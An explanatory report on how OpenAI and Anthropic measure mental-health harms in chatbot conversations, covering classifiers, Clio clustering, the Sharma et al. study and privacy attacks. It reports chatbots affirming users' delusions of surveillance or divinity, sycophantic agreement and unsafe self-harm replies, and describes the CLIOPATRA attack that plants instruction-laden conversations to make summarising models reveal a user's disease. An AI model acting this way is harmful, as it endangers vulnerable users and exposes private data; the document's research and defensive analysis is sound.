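The user and message rates for suicide are defined differently, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. The 0.15% covers users whose conversations include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% covers messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The three user rates also can't be added to conclude that 0.37% of users are in difficulty, because some people show signs in more than one category.

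OpenAI measured the reductions in real use against the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August 2025, but did not publish the underlying rates. A 65% fall could mean that non-compliant replies went from 20% of sensitive conversations to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. "Non-compliant" covers any reply that does not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, which could include a kind and harmless reply that left out a crisis line. Williams and colleagues later reported absolute rates of a few harmful replies per 100,000, which are more informative, though they concern newer models and narrower definitions.

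Clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's headline figure of 65–80%. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations and judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model. The different baseline and harder conversations could explain some of the gap.

The 71–77% agreement between clinicians applies only to replies. OpenAI did not report how often clinicians agreed that a user was showing signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, so readers cannot judge the user rates.

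OpenAI chose the conversations in the automated tests because its models handled them badly, so failure rates are much higher in the tests than in ordinary use. The apparent improvement also depends on the test. On the self-harm test in the table, the failure rate fell by about 60%, from 23% to 9%. On a separate test of replies to users with self-harm intent, which OpenAI reported in an addendum to GPT-5's system card (its published safety report), the same update cut the failure rate by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7%.

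### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI now includes mental health and emotional reliance in its routine tests of new models, and has begun to compare the results with real use. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) bases this comparison on A/B tests, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product. OpenAI warned that these results had "wide error bars" because bad replies are so rare and the groups were fairly small.

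The two methods sometimes gave opposite results. On the difficult test conversations about mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor. In real use it seemed to do slightly better, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the difference. For emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the tests but better in real use, and OpenAI had high confidence in that improvement.

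Test results and results from real users differed more in August 2026. By then OpenAI was also using tests in which a second model plays a troubled user and adapts to each reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies in simulated self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unsafe replies tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

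The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so a weakness they expose may rarely matter in practice. But an online experiment can be too small to detect a real decline in safety. If unsafe replies occur 3.7 times in 100,000, as Williams and colleagues estimated for GPT-5.4, an experiment with 100,000 replies would contain about four. Doubling the rate would add about four more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI did not give a sample size with its online result.

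These publications are about replies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but did not update the share who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional reliance.

### The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional use

The study by Phang and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, gives the most detailed public account of OpenAI's classifiers. The researchers looked for emotional engagement with ChatGPT, not delusions or self-harm. Their methods are relevant because the study ran classifiers on real conversations, compared the results with users' self-reports, and included a randomized trial.

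They built 25 classifiers in two tiers. Five check a whole conversation for a broad theme: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. The other 20 check for specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. To save computation, these 20 run only on conversations where the first tier detects a related theme, and otherwise the system records a "no". If the first tier misses a conversation, the system therefore records none of the specific behaviours for it.

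The researchers applied these classifiers to more than 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to ChatGPT and hear it answer. They compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the feature on at least one day. No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels.

Emotional engagement was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Users in the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group almost completely.

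Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time, fitting a line to the daily share of each person's conversations that triggered a given classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a minority rose. The researchers could not tell whether these people were responding to the chatbot or to something else in their lives.

A survey gave some support to the classifiers. Among roughly 400 survey respondents with enough conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This is better evidence than a classifier's output alone, although the respondents were self-selected. The researchers had otherwise validated each classifier on only a small set of internal examples. They present the results as overall patterns, not precise labels for individual conversations.

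The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who completed the trial had been randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. On average, they were less lonely at the end but socialized less. The heaviest users socialized less and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use.

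The trial cannot show that heavy use caused these problems, because participants decided how long to spend with the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. Lonelier people may have used it more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show how they would have fared without it.

The trial shows the risk of inferring causes from classifier rates. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most classifiers triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, the classifiers for the chatbot's messages triggered more often in text. The difference in ordinary use may therefore have come more from who chose voice and what they used it for than from the voice itself.

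### Harm that builds up over many messages

In 2025, a man named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion while talking to ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), he escaped it with help from another chatbot, Gemini. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the complete chats, which totaled more than a million words.

A classifier that scores one message at a time can miss an alarming trend. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it would flag none of a user's messages about a supposed discovery if they scored 0.2 in the first week, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third.

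One simple remedy is to flag a conversation if any message in it scores above a lower threshold, but this makes false flags more likely in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has a 2% chance of a false flag, and one of 1,000 messages has a 63% chance. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their method and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

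It is better to give the classifier the whole conversation, so that it can assess how a belief develops and how the user responds to doubt. Account-level scoring also combines evidence from separate conversations, for example by tracking whether a user's scores are rising, as Phang and colleagues did with fitted lines.

In 2026, OpenAI adopted "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. A request that seems ordinary by itself can then prompt a more careful reply because of something the user wrote in an earlier chat.

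In OpenAI's tests on conversations that resembled high-risk cases, better use of context improved safe replies for suicide and self-harm by 50% within one long conversation and by 39% across separate conversations. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe replies remained. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests some of these notes about vulnerable people contained mistakes.

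In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, with and without context from other conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains over earlier models.

When OpenAI introduced safety summaries, they covered only self-harm and harm to others, not delusions.

Longer context also requires longer storage. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argued that for cyberattacks and other misuse, analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because serious misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. It had therefore begun keeping business customers' data for 30 days when they used its Claude Fable 5 model. The same reasoning applies to delusions. A 30-day record would have covered Brooks's three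 weeks, but might miss the start of a delusion that took months to form.

### A company that checks its own work

OpenAI wrote the definitions behind its October 2025 figures, built the classifiers, trained the model to meet the definitions and graded the results. It also selected the clinicians, who belong to its network of advisers. Nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement.

In *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*, Tangermann reports on a New York Times essay in which Adler called the publication a "great first step". But Adler objected that OpenAI had given no comparison with the preceding months, and he wanted the company to prove that it had fixed the problem. OpenAI did report reductions in bad replies between two versions of GPT-5, but it did not show how the user rates had changed over time, so readers cannot tell whether signs of psychosis among ChatGPT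 users were becoming more common.

Adler has also argued, as Raicu recounts in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. This is a fair reason to be cautious about a post whose subtitle advertises a 65–80% improvement, but OpenAI has since published some unflattering results, including the threefold rise in unsafe replies in its simulated self-harm conversations. Selective publication is a greater concern for the user rates, because OpenAI has no regular schedule for updating them, so an omission would not be obvious. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer welcomed the original figures and hoped for new ones within six months or a year, to show whether the harms had become less common.

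OpenAI called the user rates an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. It explained that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are so rare. It later said that the estimates "come with uncertainty", according to the Pulitzer Center.

These warnings do not replace an error range. OpenAI's post gives neither the number of conversations behind the rates nor the classifiers' precision and recall, so an outsider cannot tell whether 0.07% might really be 0.02% or 0.12%. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's systems find signs of crisis among a small share of a very large number of users, but weak evidence of the exact size of that share.

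### Conversations that developers cannot monitor

Many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and may not want a company to scan their messages for signs of illness. If the developer uses human review, a stranger may also read them. People who know about the monitoring may censor themselves or go elsewhere, and the developer's count would then not include their distress.

Business customers have been able to negotiate zero data retention, which many banks, hospitals and law firms want. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement the provider analyses prompts and replies and then discards them. A classifier can still score each exchange as it happens, but the developer cannot look for a pattern over several weeks, have clinicians check old flags or apply a new definition to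 past conversations.

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule deterred some of these customers, according to The Stack. As a compromise, Anthropic offered in September 2026 to let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems still search the records for serious misuse, but the flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier. These arrangements are for companies and concern misuse such as hacking, so they offer little to someone who wants to discuss suicidal thoughts in private.

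Some conversations never reach a developer in readable form. When a developer publishes the files needed to run a model, known as an open-weight model, anyone can download it and use it on their own computer. The developer then receives no messages and may not know how many people use the model. A company can also encrypt conversations on its service so that it cannot read them. It could still put a classifier on the user's device to display a crisis line, but it would not learn how common the harms are unless the device sent back a result.

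These gaps could bias the estimates as well as shrink the sample. People with something painful to discuss have more reason than most to choose a private chatbot, and someone with a persecutory delusion may be especially keen to avoid surveillance. If so, the rate in monitored conversations would be lower than the rate among all chatbot users, and a better classifier would not correct this bias.

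## Usage analytics that summarise conversations without showing them

A classifier counts only harms its developer has already defined, and checking its flags requires someone to read private messages. Usage analytics is meant to avoid both problems by showing analysts only descriptions of groups of conversations, which may reveal patterns nobody thought to look for. Anthropic built such a system for Claude, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights.

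### From conversations to clusters

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage. An analyst samples conversations and writes one or more facets, which are questions to answer about each conversation. Ordinary software computes simple facets, such as the number of messages. A model answers the others in at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. For the man who believed his neighbours were signalling with their porch lights, it might write that the user asked whether neighbours were communicating about him through lights, and that the assistant agreed.

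A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the answers into a preset number of clusters. It assigns each answer to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The man's answer would probably be near others about surveillance, even if those users had written about cars or phones instead of porch lights.

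Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, Claude reads a sample of 50 answers from inside it and the 50 closest answers from outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from those outside answers. Claude also groups the clusters under broader headings, because a large sample can produce thousands of clusters. Finally, an automated privacy check removes descriptions that could identify a person or a small group, but it lacks the formal guarantee that differential privacy provides. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

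The facet determines what the analyst can find. If the facet is the task the user wanted done, the same man's conversation might be summarised as "interpret neighbours' behaviour". That summary omits the chatbot's agreement, so clustering and later stages cannot recover it.

The sampling method also affects how common a harm appears. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations at random, which gives each one the same weight. For others, they picked replies at random and used the conversations containing them, which favours long conversations. If delusions tend to develop in long conversations, the second method will make them look more common.

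### Open-ended and multiple-choice facets

Only open-ended facets need clustering. The system tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numeric facets, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). A researcher interested in delusions could ask, "What false belief, if any, did the chatbot affirm?" and get clusters about surveillance, secret missions or miracle cures. The researcher could instead ask, "Did the chatbot affirm a false belief?", with the answers "no", "partly", "yes" and "unclear", and get a total for each.

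The second question is in effect a classifier, so its totals have the same problems with precision and recall that any classifier has with rare events. But they are better than cluster sizes for estimating prevalence, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Small differences in how Claude words its answers can split one topic into several clusters or merge several topics into one. Anthropic therefore recommends multiple-choice facets for measuring how common something is, and open-ended facets for learning what each category contains.

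Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, cover several topics. A conversation that starts with a tax return and ends with suicidal thoughts could end up in a cluster about tax. This may happen less often than it sounds. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, the main error was that the model left out some requests in long conversations, but it usually kept the more harmful ones.

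### Finding harms that nobody had defined

Clustering can reveal a pattern that can't be seen in any single conversation. Clio once found a large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Clustering could reveal a psychological harm in the same way. One user who says he has been chosen to free a conscious chatbot might be writing fiction, but a cluster of several hundred such users would be hard to dismiss.

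Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, asked a model to summarise how conversations affected users' power over their own lives, then clustered the summaries to help develop the categories they measured. Clustering later revealed an error in one category, which was meant to capture users who treated Claude as a master. One group of flagged conversations instead involved users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

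Clusters can also help find cases that a classifier misses. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. Clusters with high scores and few flags were likely to contain missed cases. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

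This comparison finds only misses that share a theme and that Claude rates as concerning. If Claude and the classifier both label delusion reinforcement as friendly encouragement, the cluster will look harmless on both measures.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its policies, it skips the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In research, a new harm has to be common enough to form a cluster to be detected. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

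### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues produced the largest published study of psychological risk that uses this system. They examined how often conversations with Claude could lead people to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make moral judgements that were not really their own (value judgement distortion), or take actions they would regret (action distortion).

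The researchers sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025, leaving out business customers. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as debugging code, and those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measured the potential for distortion, one for each kind. The other four measured things that might make distortion more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

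When the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for evidence that the distortion had happened, which Sharma and colleagues call "actualised" distortion.

| Feature | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
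| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |

Severe reality distortion potential is the closest of these to delusion reinforcement. In one cluster, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings.

But the category is broader than delusion reinforcement. Under Opus's instructions, it also includes a chatbot endorsing the QAnon conspiracy theory, or encouraging someone to invest their life savings on the belief that the moon predicts the price of Bitcoin. Those beliefs may be false and dangerous without being clinical delusions. Fabricated information can also count as severe, so delusion reinforcement is probably only part of the 0.076%.

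Severe vulnerability is a marker of distress. It includes any suicidal thought, even a passive one, as well as an active eating disorder or ongoing physical abuse. OpenAI's 0.15% figure covered only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the two figures measure different things. None of the study's seven scales measures self-harm encouragement, and the study gives no rate for it.

Fiction made some conversations hard to interpret here as well. In one cluster of moderately vulnerable users, the conversations were long role-plays about characters with suicidal thoughts, and it was unclear whether most of these users were in distress themselves.

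The overall rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, so if programmers moved to another product, the overall rates would rise even if Claude's replies stayed the same.

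### How far to trust the ratings

To test Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the person exactly on 74% of them and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is generous, because it counts a "moderate" from the person and a "severe" from Opus as agreement, and the 0.076% figure depends on telling those two levels apart.

The test results don't show how many severe ratings in ordinary use are correct, because the test conversations were in English, came from users who had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down, and included extra cases that an earlier classifier had rated severe. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, that would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the total reported. A test of this size cannot rule that out, because even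 with no such errors in 50 conversations, the true error rate could be as high as 6% by the rule of three.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. Their confidence intervals are narrow (0.045% to 0.052% for actualised reality distortion) because the sample is very large, but the intervals account only for random sampling error, not for mistakes in the ratings.

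They tested the first filter, Haiku, more thoroughly, using 5,000 conversations with user feedback. It removed about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it removed the same share of severe reality distortion in the main sample, the true rate would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%. Opus's false alarms could affect the estimate much more.

The ratings of actualised distortion were tested least rigorously. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue that if the model were prone to false alarms, it would have produced many during their search for those examples. This is some reassurance, but they did not measure precision.

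### Potential, belief and outcome

Sharma and colleagues compare Claude to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and shapes the patient's understanding of the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether this happens depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest as the patient sees it. Similarly, a transcript can show Claude confirming a conspiracy theory without showing whether the user believed it or laughed about it with a friend afterwards.

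A conversation counts as actualised reality distortion only if the user says explicitly that they now hold a false belief, hold it more firmly, or have acted on it. "That makes sense" is not enough, but "I'm convinced now" is. Some users wrote that they had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions because of such beliefs. Most users in this group still held their beliefs and expressed no regret.

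This is closer to an outcome than anything in OpenAI's published estimates, but it is still what users wrote in the chat, and nobody checked whether they had done these things. A hospital admission would appear only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it.

Sharma and colleagues think their actualised rates are probably lower bounds, because many people who are harmed never tell Claude about it. This is plausible, but false alarms could make the rates too high. Opus classifies beliefs as true or false without being able to investigate them, so it could label someone's belief that they are being watched as false when it is true.

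The study also examines each conversation separately, so it can miss harm that builds up across several. If the man who resigned to work on prime numbers told Claude in a new chat that he regretted it, Opus would have assessed that chat without the earlier advice. In the clusters of severe cases, conversations often ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges. The method may therefore be best at finding people who keep returning to one long conversation.

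Nor can the study count people, because one user could account for several of the 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues had to use different data, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. They analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They could not identify the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who give feedback may have changed. If Claude made fewer simple mistakes, for instance, users would have sent fewer complaints about them, and troubling conversations would have become a larger share of the feedback. (Users also approved of these conversations more often than average, so a thumbs up is not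 evidence that a reply was harmless.)

### Studies by outside researchers

In all the work described so far, Anthropic's staff chose or helped choose the questions. Anthropic (2026) reports on a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, which it believes is a first for an AI company's usage data. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026.

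| Group | Subject | Product | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stanford University | How people divide work with Claude | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| University of Oxford | How users feel and how Claude behaves | Claude.ai | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | How much time coding agents save | Claude Code | 1.8% | 3.0% |

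The researchers could ask any question they could phrase as a facet of a single conversation. Anthropic's staff helped with the phrasing, and its lawyers and privacy team reviewed the final questions. Anthropic then ran the analysis, checked every cluster by hand and sent the researchers the results, but not the conversations. Privacy testers at Imperial College London later failed to identify any user from the same results.

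Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It had no right to block findings that made Claude look bad. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters about misuse and redacted only those that described how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed or removed and why, and asked for some corrections to how they described the method.

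None of the groups studied rare psychological harm. Stanford found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Oxford's study, which came closest to mental health, found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. These are correlations across ordinary conversations and do not show how Claude treats someone in a crisis.

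A study of this size could provide some evidence about the more common harms. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, 250,000 conversations would include about 190 with severe reality distortion potential. But if a researcher graded one reply from each conversation, and unsafe help with self-harm occurred at the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, there would be only about nine cases.

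Anthropic's right to remove clusters would also matter more in a study of rare harm. Removing clusters that contain 4% of conversations has little effect on a finding about half of all users, but 4% of 250,000 is 10,000 conversations, more than 50 times the number expected to have severe reality distortion potential. Removing that many could eliminate a rare harm from the results completely. There is no sign that Anthropic removed anything of this kind, and the researchers would at least have known that a cluster was missing.

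### How a facet can invent a problem

If a facet is defined as what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one. In Anthropic's hypothetical example of a facet about users' attitudes to running, someone who asks for book recommendations might be recorded as disliking running, on the grounds that readers prefer to sit still. When the facet is about harm, ordinary conversations end up in clusters that describe a problem, which makes the problem look far more common than it is.

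Anthropic's solution is to include an answer such as "nothing notable", or to run a classifier first and cluster only the conversations it flags. Sharma and colleagues did both. Their scales included "none", and Haiku removed irrelevant conversations before Opus rated the rest.

Cluster names can also be exaggerated. Claude's instructions are to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps safety staff notice real dangers but also produces false alarms. When asked about harm, Claude also tends to name a fault, however minor. It can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". Suppose Claude confirmed a persecutory delusion in five conversations and sympathised with complaints about noisy neighbours in 55 others. If all 60 fall into a cluster called "Validated beliefs about persecution by neighbours",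 a reader will overestimate the number of delusions by a factor of 12.

Some of Sharma and colleagues' findings have this weakness. To learn how distortion happened, they had Opus label the descriptions of 132 clusters, covering 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and estimated how common each behaviour was from the cluster sizes. From this, they concluded that flattering agreement was the most common mechanism and that the distortion usually escalated during the conversation. Both conclusions fit the published case reports, but Anthropic now advises against using cluster descriptions to measure prevalence. The headline rates do not have this problem because they come from ratings of individual conversations.

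Clio's published accuracy figures are of limited help because they measure only how well it identifies what people discussed. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it assigned 94% to the correct broad topic, and in a similar test on harmful topics it assigned 84% correctly. Anthropic warns against citing these results in support of facets that judge Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, the kind a study of delusions or suicidal distress would need.

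Researchers would normally catch such errors by reading some of the conversations, which this system is designed to prevent. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat but gave misleading results on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative ones.

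Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. It noticed the apparent problem because something about the clusters looked wrong. A badly phrased question about delusions could produce clusters that look believable, and neither Anthropic's reviewers nor the outside researchers would then have reason to suspect a problem.

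## What privacy protection guarantees and what it hides

Usage analytics is supposed to keep users' private information safe, and people in crisis have a lot to lose if it doesn't. Researchers also worry that privacy protections may remove the rare cases they are looking for.

### The Imperial College London audit

Before Anthropic published the results of its pilot with outside researchers, it asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. Anthropic gave the lab two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more on request. The lab could not identify anyone.

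Anthropic worked from a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system and what the attacker could do. It based its attacker on the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. This attacker has the best available AI models, knows how the clustering works and has everything Anthropic published. The attack succeeds if it ties a named person to something they discussed with Claude, or reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

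How far an attacker has to narrow a group to cause harm depends on the subject. In Anthropic's example, narrowing a cluster to 20 real people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. By the same reasoning, if a cluster is about delusions or suicide, the smallest group an attacker can narrow it to should still be very large.

The testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the project. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will make rare patterns harder to see.

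The audit is good evidence that a reader of these results cannot easily identify a user. But the testers received finished clusters, so they could not check whether an attacker might expose someone by tampering with the data before it was clustered.

### Exposing a user by planting conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that kind of attack on a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They invented 100 medical conversations and hid each one among real conversations from WildChat. The attacker wants to learn the user's disease and already knows the user's age, gender and at least one symptom. The attacker also knows which models the system uses, the minimum cluster size and a list of 47 possible diseases.

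If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's and contain instructions that steer the summarising models towards naming the disease. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the system publishes a description. Otherwise the cluster stays at 49 and the system discards it. The attacker can therefore infer whether the target is present from whether a description appears, even though the minimum is meant to hide individuals.

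| Models in the copy of Clio | Conversations | Symptoms known | Diseases extracted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

In the remaining cases the attacker made no guess. When the attack named a disease, it was right 98% of the time with Qwen and every time with Claude. The headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a family of open-weight models that Clio's prompts were not designed for. The figures for Claude are more relevant to Anthropic's users, and they fall steeply as the sample grows. Even so, allowing an attack to expose two people in 100 with complete confidence is a serious failure for a system that promises privacy.

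Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's automated privacy check separately on 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy, often on the grounds that they contained no names or addresses.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk from this kind of attack when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its threat model, it argues that planting conversations is possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an outsider would not know when to plant them. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a tight enough cluster, and get past automated and human review.

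Random sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000. An attacker would need to plant about 49,000 to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attack might take millions of conversations, but they say malicious actors routinely operate on that scale, citing Anthropic's own threat intelligence report. They add that outside researchers, or people those researchers know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's threat model covers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who ask malicious questions, but not someone who does both.

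For now, the attack is a poor way to expose a particular Claude user. But that protection comes mostly from the volume of traffic, so a smaller company or a narrower study would have less protection.

### What differential privacy promises

Clio's safeguards depend on how well models follow instructions to leave things out. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an analysis publishes. Suppose D is a set of conversations and D′ is the same set with one conversation added or removed. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

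P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy requires the probability of any result to be nearly the same with or without any one conversation. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the probability can differ, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often around one in a million.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that an employee's conversation about persecution is in a dataset. If δ is zero, the published results can raise that estimate only by a limited amount, even if the employer knows every other conversation in the data.

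| ε | Odds can rise by a factor of | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.04% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn much less. But at an ε of 10 the formal guarantee is close to worthless, so a claim that a system "uses differential privacy" means little unless it includes the value of ε.

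Analysts usually achieve the guarantee by adding random noise. If each conversation adds at most one to a count, the noise typically has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. The published count will usually be within two or three of the true count when ε is 1, and within about 30 when ε is 0.1.

### Urania, Google's private version of Clio

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built differential privacy into a system modelled on Clio. A model still summarises each conversation and turns the summary into an embedding, but Urania then adds noise at three points:

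1. The clustering algorithm chooses noisy cluster centres, so no single conversation can move a centre much.
2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to each cluster's keyword totals.

Another model then writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone. It is not given the conversations or their summaries, so planted instructions cannot make it repeat someone's secret. Each noisy step uses part of a total ε, the privacy budget.

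Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with Claude models. The diseases it named were correct 48% of the time at an ε of 25 and 65% of the time at an ε of 50, compared with 100% for Clio. Both settings are much weaker than anyone should use in practice, but Urania still did better than Clio's privacy check.

Stronger privacy protection hides more detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified Clio on the same public chatbot conversations and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. With an ε of 10 for the clustering step and 5 for the keywords, Urania found 72%. When the privacy protection was strengthened by lowering those values to 2 and 1, it found 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

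When the researchers reduced the clustering ε from 10 to 8, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. They suspect that private clustering may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which.

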